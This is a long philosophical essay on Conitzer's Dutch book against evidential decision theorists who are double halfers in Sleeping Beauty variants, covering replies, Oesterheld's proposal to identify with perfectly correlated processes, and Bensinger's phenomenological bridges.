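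Oesterheld's derivation fails at a corresponding point, when it adds back the histories in which the observation never occurs and assumes they are worth the same whatever the agent does. BG contains no white room, but bet 2 is worth −24 in BG if Beauty accepts in black rooms and 0 if she doesn't. Her choice in the white room is evidence about whether she accepts in black rooms.

Conitzer also explains the loss from the perspective of a causal thirder, who thinks the evidential halfer makes two mistakes. EDT counts an act's effects once for every awakening *like* the present one, and halfing gives no extra weight to a world that contains several awakenings *indistinguishable* from the present one. These mistakes cancel if Beauty can't tell any of the similar awakenings apart. But white and black awakenings are alike and distinguishable, so the evidential halfer still counts the extra purchases,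 with no underweighting to offset them.

The errors can also fail to cancel in the other direction. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which ten people sit in a room, hidden from one another. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads he puts a red jacket on that person only, and on tails he puts one on all ten. He then offers everyone in red a deal that pays $1 + C$ on heads and costs 1 on tails. A double halfer in red keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, since both worlds contain someone in red. If she expects all ten to choose alike and cares about the total, accepting is worth $\tfrac12(1+C) - \tfrac12 \cdot 10$. This equals the ex ante value and is negative for any $C$ below 9.

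But people with the same evidence might still choose differently, perhaps because of unconscious differences between them. If she treats her choice as no evidence about theirs, she values the deal at $\tfrac12(1+C) - \tfrac12 = C/2$ and accepts for any positive $C$. Halfing gives the tails world no extra weight for its ten people in red, and in this case EDT doesn't count them either.

In his companion paper on self-locating beliefs, Conitzer gives a smaller example in which the evidential halfer chooses badly, without a Dutch book. A three-sided coin lands Heads, Tails or Edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once on Heads and once on Tails, with a different observation in each case. On Edge she wakes twice and has each observation once. At every awakening she chooses Left, which pays 3 on Heads or Tails, or Right, which pays 2 on Edge. Before the toss, the expected value of always choosing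 Left is $\tfrac23 \cdot 3 = 2$, and that of always choosing Right is $\tfrac13 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 4/3$.

When Beauty has the first observation, she can rule out Tails, and Heads and Edge get 1/2 each. EDT then values Left at $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 3/2$ and Right at $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 2$, so she chooses Right. Left would have paid in the Tails world she ruled out. By symmetry, she also chooses Right when she has the second observation. Under CDT, Right is worth only 1, so a causal agent chooses Left, which matches the best plan.

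### Denying that one room is evidence about the other

An evidential Beauty could decline bet 2 if her choice in a white room were no evidence about her choice in a black one. Tewolde and colleagues build this independence into their equilibrium concepts by assuming that a player at one observation has no influence over what she does at any other. That is a legitimate way to define an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that a person in a white room would be right to infer nothing about her choice in a black one.

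Conitzer describes a version of the story in which Beauty could reasonably treat the two choices as independent. Before the experiment, she learns from a neurological examination that the part of her brain that makes decisions in white rooms is entirely separate from the part that makes them in black rooms. But the objection to EDT needs only one version in which the bets guarantee a loss. Suppose she learns instead that the colour of the room has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions. It then seems unreasonable for her to treat her choice in the white room as no evidence about her choice in the black one.

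Conitzer thinks Beauty should expect to make the same choice in both rooms even if nobody has examined her brain, as in his comparison with Kim. She would need a specific reason to expect otherwise, just as we would in Kim's case if, for example, we learned that Kim hears badly with her right ear and finds this very frustrating. The bets still work if Beauty allows a small chance, say 1%, that the colour affects her choice.

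Beauty might reply that she already knows her own reasoning well enough before she chooses that her choice gives her no new evidence. This would block the inference from white to black, but it would also block the inference between two awakenings that look the same. An evidential halfer needs the second inference, because without it she considers Hitchcock's second ticket fair and is again vulnerable to his Dutch book.

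She could instead try to accept the first inference and reject the second, but EDT doesn't allow this. The first inference is certain, because a deterministic reasoner with exactly the same information must choose the same way twice. The second is only very strong, because a difference in colour could always change the choice. But EDT works with conditional probabilities, and a probability just short of 1 has almost the same effect on expected utility as certainty.

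*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, the 2026 defence of halfing, shows how much halfers rely on such inferences. It answers Hitchcock by rejecting CDT as unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem, and it describes an evidential Beauty as believing that her other self "will make the same decision as the one she is making now". Taken literally, this applies even when the two rooms have different colours, and a Beauty who believes it loses 2 to Conitzer's bookie.

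A more drastic change would limit EDT to evidence about the environment, such as whether one has a brain lesion or what a predictor has done, and ignore evidence about similar decisions, whether one's own or another agent's. Conitzer's bets don't appear to apply to such a theory, though he is unsure whether anyone can state it coherently. One difficulty is that if a predictor runs a copy of the agent, as in Taylor's model of Newcomb's problem, her prediction is itself a similar decision. The restricted theory would also no longer recommend cooperating with one's exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, which is one of the results that attract people to EDT.

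### Whether a sure loss over time shows irrationality

Philosophers first used Dutch books to test beliefs held at a single time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey remarked only in passing that someone whose degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability would be vulnerable to a Dutch book. Conitzer's bookie instead offers his bets over three days, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who loses to a series of bets spread over time has made a mistake.

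They largely agree that the loss proves nothing if the bookie knows more than his customer. Hitchcock illustrated this with two bets against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on heads. After she wakes on Monday, she pays the bookie 20 for a ticket that pays 30 on tails. Her credence in tails is then 2/3, so she considers the price fair. She has spent 35 and will collect 30 either way.

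But the bookie has to know that it is Monday, which Beauty doesn't know. If he sold the second ticket at every awakening, she would buy it twice on tails, spending 55 in total and collecting 60. If she knew that he sells it only on Mondays, she could infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in tails would fall to 1/2 and she would decline. Conitzer adds that it makes no difference whether the bookie himself knows the day or someone else stops him from making the offer on Tuesday. The offers as a whole must not depend on anything that Beauty can't know.

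Conitzer's own bets meet this condition. The bookie needs to know only the colour of the room to decide what to offer, so he could go through the experiment alongside Beauty, sleeping when she sleeps and forgetting what she forgets. He could even explain the scheme to her on Sunday. She would still buy bet 1, since it adds 1 to her expected total whatever she does later, and she would still accept bet 2 each time he offered it. She would lose even though she understood exactly what the bookie was doing, which Conitzer takes as perhaps the strongest sign that she is to some degree irrational.

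*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies to arguments of this kind, although its main target is Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to do so, because she has no observation to update on yet and can see that the bets together lose money. In Conitzer's case, binding herself to refuse bet 2 would save her 3 in expectation. If she can't bind herself, she has to choose when she wakes, using the beliefs she has then and the acts still open to her. On this view, a world that her evidence has ruled out doesn't exist and should carry no weight, so she isn't biased in leaving out BG or mistaken in accepting bet 2.

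This reply is consistent, but it gives up the main practical argument for combining EDT with double halfing, that the combination matches the best plan. The essay accepts this consequence. It cites Conitzer's example to show that double halfers also fail the test, and concludes that the test gives evidential agents no reason to avoid thirding.

A commenter on the essay objected that an agent who can modify herself will want to stop updating in this way, so most later agents won't update, and it would be strange if almost nobody followed the correct rule. The reply in the thread was that those agents' predecessors bound them not to update, and an agent whom nobody has bound has no reason to act like them.

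Others reject this form of argument more generally. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, holds that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions rather than outward actions, and so rejects attempts to infer what it is rational to believe or prefer from how rational agents behave over time. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that such arguments can mislead, because there is one for the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that your current credence should match the credence you expect to have later, and that principle has many compelling counterexamples. Briggs proposed a test for telling good Dutch book arguments from bad ones, but the paper argues that the test's standard for coherence is too strict.

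According to the theorems behind these arguments, people who update by conditional probability are safe from sure loss. As Gallow explains in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, the theorems assume that if one might learn a certain thing, one could not instead have learned something else compatible with it. Beauty's situation violates this assumption, because she wakes in both a white and a black room in WO and BO. So her loss doesn't show that she updated badly. This doesn't affect Conitzer's objection to her decision rule, because a causal agent with exactly the same credences turns bet 2 down.

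### Two Beauties with one account

The same trouble arises without memory loss. In Conitzer's second version, two women, White and Black, are psychological twins. White wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a black one. If both wake, they wake at the same time in separate rooms, so WO and BO merge into a single world, WB, with probability 1/2. Only White wakes in world W, and only Black wakes in world B. They can't communicate, and they bet from a joint account whose balance both want to maximize. Beforehand, each buys half of bet 1, which costs her 10 and pays 21 if only one of them wakes.

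| | W (1/4) | WB (1/2) | B (1/4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1, both halves | 22 | −20 | 22 |
| Bet 2, White | −24 | 9 | asleep |
| Bet 2, Black | asleep | 9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When White wakes, she gives WB credence 2/3 and expects Black to choose as she does. Bet 2 is again worth $\tfrac23 \cdot 18 - \tfrac13 \cdot 24 = +4$ to her, so she accepts it, and Black does the same. White knows who she is, and she gets the 2/3 by ordinary conditional probability, dividing the 1/2 for WB by the 3/4 chance that she wakes. The dispute between halfers and thirders therefore does not affect this version.

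Conitzer is less sure that this loss shows irrationality. Rational agents can together bring about an outcome that all of them would prefer to avoid, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. But White and Black want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in the usual examples. A single bookie would also know more than either woman alone, so Conitzer uses two bookies who share an account, each of whom goes through the experiment with one of the women.

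*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends causal agents who lose in a two-player game. A causal agent paired with another causal agent loses 5, while evidential agents paired with each other gain 5 on average. But each causal agent is already doing as well as she can with the partner she has, since choosing otherwise would have given her an expected loss of 15. She loses because she is paired with another causal agent, so the loss doesn't count against her rationality.

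White can't defend herself in this way. Whether Black accepts or declines, White's purchase changes the expected value of the account by $\tfrac23 \cdot 9 - \tfrac13 \cdot 24 = -2$. She would have to object that this calculation holds Black's choice fixed while varying her own, as defenders of EDT do in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. But two copies in that dilemma do better if both cooperate than if both defect, while the twins, judged in advance, do worse if both accept than if both decline.

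### Responses in print

No defender of EDT seems to have published a direct reply to Conitzer's paper. The closest responses are Dutch books against CDT. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives one, in a generalised Sleeping Beauty scenario, against causal thirders, whom Conitzer's bets leave unharmed. If that argument and Conitzer's proof about additive games are both right, the scenario must lie outside that class of games. Together with Hitchcock's bets against causal halfers, the argument makes a case against CDT whichever rule for credence one adopts. According to the 2020 paper, CDT goes wrong because it lets the value of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision. Conitzer's diagnosis of EDT is nearly the reverse, that Beauty loses because she no longer counts a world she knows to be impossible.

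Conitzer later helped construct a Dutch book against CDT too. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, and extends it to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss. So both theories are vulnerable to Dutch books, and this vulnerability is a reason to prefer one theory only if its losses are more excusable than the other's. But CDT's vulnerability gives an evidential Beauty in a white room no reason to turn down bet 2.

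## What changes if you count every perfectly correlated object as yourself

When an evidential Beauty in the white room works out where she might be, she counts only white rooms, so she rules out world BG. But when she works out what accepting is worth, she also counts her purchases in black rooms. A causal agent avoids the loss by leaving black rooms out of both calculations. Under Oesterheld's proposal, an agent identifies with everything perfectly correlated with her, so she would include black rooms in both.

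A phenomenological bridge, in the title of Oesterheld's blog post *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, is a rule for deciding which physical processes in a model of the world are the agent having a given observation. The idea of identifying with everything perfectly correlated with you did not come from Conitzer's example. This counts in its favour, since it is easy to invent a rule that avoids losing to one particular bookie. But Oesterheld's comment does not apply the idea to the bets, so the calculations that follow are a reconstruction.

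An instance is any object or moment that an agent counts as herself. Ordinarily, Beauty's instances are the moments that match her observation. Under the identification proposal, they are the moments at which the choice is certain to match hers, whatever the chooser sees. In other respects she reasons like an evidential double halfer, with instances in place of matching moments, and values an act by supposing that every instance performs it.

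Oesterheld and Conitzer later explored a similar idea with Emery Cooper in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They consider a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor does not literally simulate the agent, and suggest that she should perhaps still think she might be the prediction. One possible reason is that whether she identifies with something ought to depend only on how it behaves or functions, and the prediction always matches her act. If her credence that she is the prediction is 1/2, even CDT recommends taking only the closed box. Doing so gains a million if she is the prediction and costs a thousand if she is not, so on average it is worth 499,500 more than taking both boxes.

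### The white room again

Suppose Beauty is certain that the colour of the room does not influence her choice. Her instances are then all the awakenings at which the bookie offers her bet 2, whether the room is white or black. The grey awakenings are not instances, because she has nothing to choose there. World BG has no white room, but it contains an instance, so she no longer rules it out.

| World | Instances | Credence with double halfing | Credence with thirding | Gain if every instance accepts |
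| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WG | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | −24 |
| WO | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 18 |
| BO | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 18 |
| BG | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | −24 |

With double halfing, accepting bet 2 is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot(-24) + \tfrac12\cdot 18 = -12 + 9 = -3.$$

Accepting is worth −3 and declining is worth 0, so she declines. She declines in a black room for the same reason. On Sunday, the policy of always accepting is also worth −3. She still buys bet 1, which is worth 1 on its own, so she follows the best plan.

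The proposal also gives the right choice in Conitzer's three-sided coin example, where an evidential halfer chose Right after either observation although Left was the better plan. If Beauty counts both observations as her own, she can't rule out Heads or Tails, and each of the three results keeps its probability of 1/3. Left is then worth 2 and Right 4/3, as before the toss, so she chooses Left.

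Identification also avoids Briggs's objection that, in Technicolor Beauty, the colour of the paper changes a halfer's credence in heads. If Beauty would choose the same way on seeing red and on seeing blue, she has an instance in all four worlds, so her credence stays at 1/2.

None of this helps an evidential thirder. With the thirding credences in the table, accepting bet 2 is worth $\tfrac23\cdot 18 - \tfrac13\cdot 24 = +4$, exactly as before. The colour never affected her credence in Opposite in the first place. There are twice as many offers under Opposite as under Grey, and this is true whether she counts the offers in white rooms only or in both. The value of accepting bet 2 under all four pairings is as follows:

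| Pairing | Only white rooms count as hers | White and black rooms count as hers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDT with double halfing | +4 | −3 |
| EDT with thirding | +4 | +4 |
| CDT with double halfing | −2 | −15/2 |
| CDT with thirding | −2 | −2 |

Identification changes the decision only for EDT with double halfing. With the three-sided coin, a thirder who identifies this way gives Edge a credence of 1/2, values Left at 3/2 and Right at 2, and still chooses Right. As Conitzer points out, an evidential thirder can miss the best plan even when every awakening looks the same, so there was no reason to expect identification to fix the problem.

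### The derivation for a class of observations

The result for double halfing does not depend on these particular bets. Let $K$ be the class of observations isomorphic to $o$, including $o$ itself. For example, white and black belong to the same class. Let $\#_K(h)$ be the number of moments in the history $h$ at which the agent has an observation from $K$. The policy $\pi_{K \to a}$ plays $a$ at every observation in $K$ and agrees with $\pi$ everywhere else. This assumes that corresponding acts have the same label throughout $K$. If $a$ is a randomised act, the instances share the probabilities but may get different results.

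Double halfing over instances gives

$$V_K(a) = \sum_{h \text{ with } K}\;\sum_{i \text{ in } K} \frac{P(h \mid \pi_{K \to a})}{P(K \mid \pi_{K \to a})}\cdot\frac{1}{\#_K(h)}\;U(h),$$

where $i$ runs over the instances in $h$ and $P(K \mid \pi_{K \to a})$ is the probability that at least one of them occurs. The inner sum has $\#_K(h)$ identical terms, so the count cancels as it did for a single observation. As before, neither $P(K \mid \pi_{K \to a})$ nor the contribution of the histories that contain no observation from $K$ depends on $a$. The best act is therefore the one that maximises

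$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi_{K \to a})\;U(h),$$

which is the ex ante expected utility of $\pi_{K \to a}$.

BG, the world on which Oesterheld's original derivation failed, contains an observation from $K$, so the sum here includes it from the start. Thirding omits the factor $1/\#_K(h)$, so each history counts once per instance. This doubles the weight of WO and BO and changes −3 to +4.

This fits Conitzer's explanation of the loss, which is that EDT's overcounting and halfing's underweighting cancel only if both apply to the same awakenings. Identifying with everything perfectly correlated with you ensures that they do, because both then use the same test, which is whether the choices are alike.

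The derivation compares only policies that prescribe the same act throughout $K$. This restriction doesn't exclude the best policy for bet 2, because accepting in white rooms and declining in black ones is worth $\tfrac14(-24 + 9 + 9 + 0) = -3/2$, which is worse than always declining. But if the best policy assigned different acts to isomorphic observations, an agent who identified across all of them could not find it.

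We can also describe the change in terms of information sets, the game theorists' name for sets of moments that a player can't tell apart. Identification joins the isomorphic information sets into one, so the agent can change what she does at all of them at once, which the EDT equilibria of Tewolde and colleagues don't allow.

Identifying with everything perfectly correlated with her also helps the forgetful player, who was stuck going left twice for a payoff of 1 when going right twice would have given her 2. Her two decisions are isomorphic, since swapping "first" and "second" doesn't change the payoffs. If she counts both moments as herself, she compares 1 with 2 and goes right. An agent who escapes Conitzer's bookie by treating her choices at different observations as independent would still go left, because she ignores the evidence that each choice gives about the other.

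### Setting aside the colour

To get this result, Beauty has to disregard the white walls in front of her. BG has no white room, yet she gives it a credence of 1/4. The proposal is even stranger for White and Black, the twins who bet from a joint account. White knows which twin she is and has forgotten nothing. If she counts Black as herself, bet 2 is worth −3 to her and she declines it, but only because she gives a credence of 1/4 to world B, in which White is asleep.

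One can defend this by arguing that the colour doesn't affect her decision. Suppose Beauty leaves her betting to a small machine that receives a signal whenever the bookie offers bet 2 but cannot detect colour. The signal arrives in all four worlds, so a designer who wanted the machine to do well would weigh all four equally and set it to decline. If Beauty is certain that she chooses alike in white and black rooms, she is in the same position as the machine. She sees the colour, but it makes no difference to what she decides, so if she is disposed to accept in the white room, she is disposed to accept in BG too.

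The objection is that there is more to Beauty than the part of her that decides about bet 2. She knows that BG is not the actual world, and she would use this knowledge if the bookie offered her something else. Suppose that in white and black rooms alike he also sells a ticket for 1 that pays 10 if the coins landed BG. The two rooms don't pose the same decision about this ticket, because swapping the colours would turn a ticket on BG into a ticket on WG. So when Beauty considers the ticket in the white room, she has no instances in black rooms, gives BG a credence of 0, and declines. But when she considers bet 2 a moment later, she gives BG a credence of 1/4, at which the ticket would have been worth buying. Her credence changes with the bet she is considering, even though her evidence about the coins stays the same. Conitzer found it hard to accept that credences should depend on such details,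 and the example supports him.

Perhaps the 1/4 is only the weight Beauty should give BG in a choice that someone just like her would also have made there, and not a belief. Then she doesn't believe anything absurd. But *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* says she should choose by what she believes, and she no longer does.

She can, however, reach −3 without giving any credence to BG. Suppose she treats herself as a random draw from the instances in her world, then updates on the colour in the ordinary way. This is the self-sampling assumption with a reference class that includes the white and black awakenings but not the grey ones. A randomly drawn instance sees white with probability 1 in WG, 1/2 in WO and BO, and 0 in BG. Her credences are therefore 1/2 in WG, 1/4 each in WO and BO, and 0 in BG. Opposite gets 1/2, so accepting is again worth $\tfrac12\cdot 18 - \tfrac12\cdot 24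 = -3$.

The same thing happens in any problem that is fully symmetric between two colours. Every world then has an equally likely mirror image with the colours swapped, and the two bring the same total winnings if she makes the same choice whichever colour she sees. If a fraction $f$ of the instances in a world see white, a fraction $1-f$ of those in its mirror image do, so seeing white doesn't change the pair's combined weight relative to other pairs. It only moves weight between two worlds with the same winnings, as it moves BG's weight to WG.

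This seems the better way to state the proposal where the symmetry is exact, since Beauty can believe what she sees. It leaves her with a reference class that depends on the decision she faces. Identification gives her a principle for defining that class, which is to include the moments at which she would choose as she does now. But whether she would make the same choice at two moments depends on what the bookie offers at each, so the bets still help determine the class.

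Defining the class this way does not expose her to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. She faces their Monday offer exactly once whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the class for that offer has one member in each world. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and she declines the offer.

### A one per cent doubt

So far Beauty has been certain that the choice in the black room matches hers. Suppose instead that it matches with probability $p$, whichever way she chooses, and that she does not identify with the chooser there. In the white room, her credence that the other room is black is 2/3. The value of accepting, minus the value of declining, is then

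$$\left[\tfrac13(-24) + \tfrac23(9 + 9p)\right] - \tfrac23\cdot 9(1-p) = 12p - 8.$$

She accepts whenever $p$ is above 2/3. At $p = 1/2$, her choice gives her no evidence about the other room, and the result is −2, the same as for a causal agent.

At 99 per cent, accepting is worth 3.88 more than declining, so she accepts. At 100 per cent, Oesterheld's proposal applies, so she identifies with the black-room chooser, values accepting at −3, and declines.

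Conitzer's footnote allowing for a one per cent doubt is a serious problem for the proposal taken literally, although it predates Oesterheld's blog post by two years. A Beauty with a one per cent doubt is not certain that any black-room choice matches hers, so she has nobody in a black room to identify with. She accepts in white rooms, accepts in black rooms by the same calculation, and loses 2 in every world.

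On Sunday she can foresee that she will decline bet 2 if she is certain that the colour is irrelevant, but will accept it and lose about 3 on average if she has a slight doubt. She should therefore be willing to pay almost 3 for an operation that guarantees that the colour can't affect her, even though removing the doubt changes the evidential value of accepting by only 0.12. Certainty is also probably never available outside a thought experiment, since even two phones running the same program can give different outputs because of a hardware fault.

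A defender could reply that whether something is you is a yes-or-no question, so the answer has to change abruptly somewhere. This is less persuasive because the change matters so much. A stronger reply is that double halfing already makes sudden jumps without identification. Suppose the light is so dim that Beauty can't tell white from black, though she would notice grey. Every offer of bet 2 then looks the same to her, her credence in Opposite is 1/2, and she declines because accepting is worth −3.

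Now let her toss a fair coin of her own before answering each offer. The toss has no connection with the colours or the bets. But if coin 2 landed Opposite, she gets two offers, and the chance that she sees heads at least once is 3/4. If it landed Grey, she gets one offer and the chance is 1/2. When she sees heads, an ordinary double halfer therefore raises her credence in Opposite from 1/2 to 3/5. If she expects to choose alike after heads and after tails, accepting is worth

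$$\tfrac35\cdot 18 - \tfrac25\cdot 24 = \tfrac65,$$

and she accepts. By symmetry, she also accepts when she sees tails. An irrelevant coin toss has reversed her decision, just as the last one per cent did for the agent who identifies. An identifying Beauty who is certain that the toss can't affect her choice ignores it and declines. The jumps come from the all-or-nothing way in which double halfing rules out worlds, and identification changes what sets them off. That makes the jump at 100 per cent easier to understand, but it is still a defect, because it leaves an agent with a tiny doubt open to the same sure loss.

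A graded form of identification would remove this defect. Cooper and colleagues show how it might work when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75 per cent of the time. They model her as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the closed box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes that box alone. The agent's credence that she is in a simulation is then 1/4 if she is a halfer and 1/3 if she is a thirder, compared with 1/2 if the predictor always simulates her. They use the method to support CDT, but an evidential double halfer can adapt it.

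Suppose that with probability $2p - 1$ the choice in a black room comes from the same process as the choice in a white room, and that otherwise it is random. The two choices then match with probability $(2p-1) + \tfrac12(2-2p) = p$. Beauty counts the black-room chooser as an instance only if the process is the same. Before rescaling, WG, WO and BO have a weight of 1/4 each, and BG has a weight of $(2p-1)/4$ instead of 1/4 or nothing. The weights add up to $(1+p)/2$. Accepting instead of declining loses 24 in WG and in the part of BG that remains, and gains $18p$ on average in WO and BO. Its value is

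$$\frac{\tfrac14\left[-24 + 36p - 24(2p-1)\right]}{(1+p)/2} = -\frac{6p}{1+p}.$$

This falls smoothly from −2 at $p = 1/2$ to −3 at $p = 1$. At 99 per cent it is about −2.98, so Beauty declines and Conitzer's footnote no longer applies to her.

But an imperfect match can arise without exact copying mixed with noise. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Dorothea, who must cooperate with her twin Theodora or betray her. Theodora makes the same choice twice, with no memory of the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $x$, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability $\tfrac16 + 2x^2 - \tfrac43x^3$. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. On this model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirding Dorothea has a credence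 of only 1/7 that she is the real one.

That number depends on the model. Adding a fourth simulation each time and having Theodora ignore it would lower the credence to 1/9 without changing her behaviour. This doesn't matter for a causal agent, because the paper proves that every such model supports the same policies, including the ex ante optimal ones. However, an exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence has a particular polynomial form. Approximate models cover any continuous dependence, but in some discontinuous cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best plan.

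If an evidential Beauty identifies with objects by degree, she also gives up the simplicity of Oesterheld's sentence. A 99 per cent match could come from one process that runs in both rooms and occasionally misfires, or from two unrelated processes that nearly always agree. Only the first case has a shared process for her to identify with, even though the rate of agreement is the same in both.

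## Which physical objects are you?

The narrator of Beauty's story says which awakenings are hers. Taylor's model likewise includes a list of the states in which the agent receives each observation, and Oesterheld's count $\#_o(h)$ relies on that list. An agent who is part of the world has no such list. At best, she has a physical description of how the world might be and must work out which parts of it are her. This problem led Oesterheld to the identification proposal.

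### Data on one side, physics on the other

In September 2017, a month before the blog post with the proposal, Oesterheld illustrated the problem with five possible worlds. Each has a prior probability of 1/5 and might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. The agent makes an observation $o$ and can do either $a$ or $b$.

| World | What it contains | Credence after observing $o$ |
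| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no agents | 0 |
| 2 | no agents | 0 |
| 3 | no agent who observes $o$ | 0 |
| 4 | one agent who observes $o$, and she does $a$ | 1/2 |
| 5 | one agent who observes $o$, and she does $b$ | 1/2 |

Doing $a$ is then conclusive evidence for world 4, and doing $b$ is conclusive evidence for world 5. If world 4 is better, EDT recommends $a$.

The hard part of this calculation is filling in the middle column. It is easy to say that a world of rocks contains no agents, but $o$ is a piece of data, such as a string of numbers, while world 4 is a grid of cells, none of them labeled $o$. Learning about a world that one is part of is called naturalized induction. Part of the difficulty is how to weight worlds that contain different numbers of matching agents, which thirders and halfers dispute. Oesterheld was concerned with the earlier step of finding the agents at all.

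Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, describes the mismatch between experience and physics as a type error, and calls a hypothesis that connects the two a phenomenological bridge hypothesis. His example is an imaginary agent, Cai, who sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are white, black or grey, and that the patches show the four tiles next to it. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. In the first, cyan always means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey, but the rules by which tiles change have several exceptions. In the second, the only physical rule is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The two hypotheses predict different colours for the next moment.

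So a simpler bridge can require more complicated physics, and vice versa. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges must be as simple as possible, Cai will conclude that the world is made of things shaped exactly like its own sensations.

Solomonoff induction, the usual ideal of inductive reasoning, avoids the problem by treating the reasoner as something outside the world that receives a stream of data. Bensinger calls such induction Cartesian and thinks that defining the naturalized problem requires explaining the limits of Cartesian induction.

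### Matching outputs

Most of Bensinger's examples connect sensations to physical causes, but he also allows a bridge from a decision to the behaviour that follows it. The identification proposal uses only this second kind of connection. In the September post, Oesterheld had considered saying that a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. If implementation is a yes-or-no matter, he added, one could simply require perfect correlation. A process $X$ is then an instance of the agent if, for every act $a$ open to her,

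$$P(X \text{ outputs } a \mid \text{she does } a) = 1.$$

The test doesn't depend on what $X$ sees or how it works inside, so the black-room chooser can count as Beauty even while Beauty is looking at white walls.

Applying the test requires a code for reading outputs off physical processes. The code has to be fixed in advance, because almost anything can be made to agree with Beauty if the code is chosen afterwards. For example, one could let the temperature of a rock mean "accept" at exactly those moments when she accepted. For bet 2, the obvious code is whether she hands over 24, since nothing else affects her winnings. But a grid of cells contains no money, so someone has to say which patterns of cells count as buying a ticket. The test thus replaces a bridge from sensations to physical patterns with a bridge from acts to physical patterns. The second may be easier to specify, because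 the agent's utility function already has to pick out the outcomes she cares about in the same grid.

Taken literally, the proposal also has Beauty identify with objects that make no choices. Suppose the bookie writes "sold" or "refused" in a ledger after each offer. The entry is certain to match Beauty's choice, so the proposal counts it as her. This is harmless for an evidential double halfer, because extra instances don't change a world's total probability, and an entry about bet 2 exists only in worlds where she also chooses. But if the bookie made ten copies of each entry when coin 2 landed Opposite, a thirder would have to become more confident in Opposite.

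The test also depends on whose certainty it uses. In a deterministic world such as a cellular automaton, every process has exactly one output, so correlation can't be defined within world 4 alone. It has to be defined across the worlds that somebody considers possible, weighted by that person's credences. If the credences are Beauty's, a slight doubt means that the instance in the black room doesn't count as her, even if the same brain process in fact makes both choices. A neurological examination that removed the doubt would make it count. If the credences belong to a better-informed designer, Beauty may have instances she doesn't know about, and she can't use the rule to decide. Her own credences are the better choice for a decision rule, but then which objects she is depends on how much she knows.

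### Two ways to sort a list

Oesterheld at first thought the behavioural test pointed in the right direction but was inappropriate as a solution. His main objection was that two processes can produce all the same outputs without having similar experiences, which he illustrated with two sorting methods.

A phenomenological bridge is supposed to establish that a process is having the agent's observation, and a match in output is poor evidence of this. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, return the same answer for every list but do very different work. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given 4, 2, 3, 1, it goes through 4, then 2 4, then 2 3 4, then 1 2 3 4. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results. It turns 4 2 and 3 1 into 2 4 and 1 3, then combines these into 1 2 3 4. Given a thousand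 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. If it is like anything to be a sorting program, there is no reason to think it is like the same thing in both cases.

A rival criterion identifies you by what you observe. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a commentary on choice and copies, holds that if two physical copies are in rooms similar enough that they observe the same things, there is no real question about which one is you, because both are: "You are the pattern, not the meat." Once the copies see different things, they become different people. By this standard, the Beauty who sees white walls is not the one who sees black walls, however reliably they agree. This lets her believe what she sees, but an evidential double halfer who adopts the criterion is again vulnerable to Conitzer's bookie.

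One can answer the sorting objection by separating two purposes that a bridge might serve. Beauty's winnings depend on whether she buys the ticket, not on the reasoning that led her to buy it. If she cares about what some process experiences, perhaps because it can suffer, that concern belongs in her utility function, and she can care about the process without identifying with it. So a match in output is enough for deciding what to do. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on anthropic reasoning, had similarly argued that it shouldn't matter to an agent whether a predictor simulates her, in which case she might be the simulation, or predicts her without simulating her.

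But the reply answers a different question. Cai has to predict the next colours it will see, and knowing that some process elsewhere in the grid would make the same decisions does not help, since that process may be receiving different colours. So the behavioural test cannot replace Bensinger's bridges for making predictions. This also explains the odd credence of 1/4 in BG, which Beauty gets by predicting what she will see with a bridge suited only to making decisions.

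Oesterheld's second objection was that two random variables can depend on each other in ways that no single number expresses, so it is unclear how a correlation could determine the probability that a process implements an algorithm. Theodora, for example, betrayed or cooperated according to a cubic polynomial in her twin's probability of cooperating. Requiring perfect correlation avoids this objection but means accepting the sudden jump at 100 per cent. At the end of the September post, he wondered whether it might be more reasonable to keep ordinary EDT and count as yourself anything that could potentially be you. In his later comment on Taylor's theorem, he offered identification with perfectly correlated objects as his own solution.

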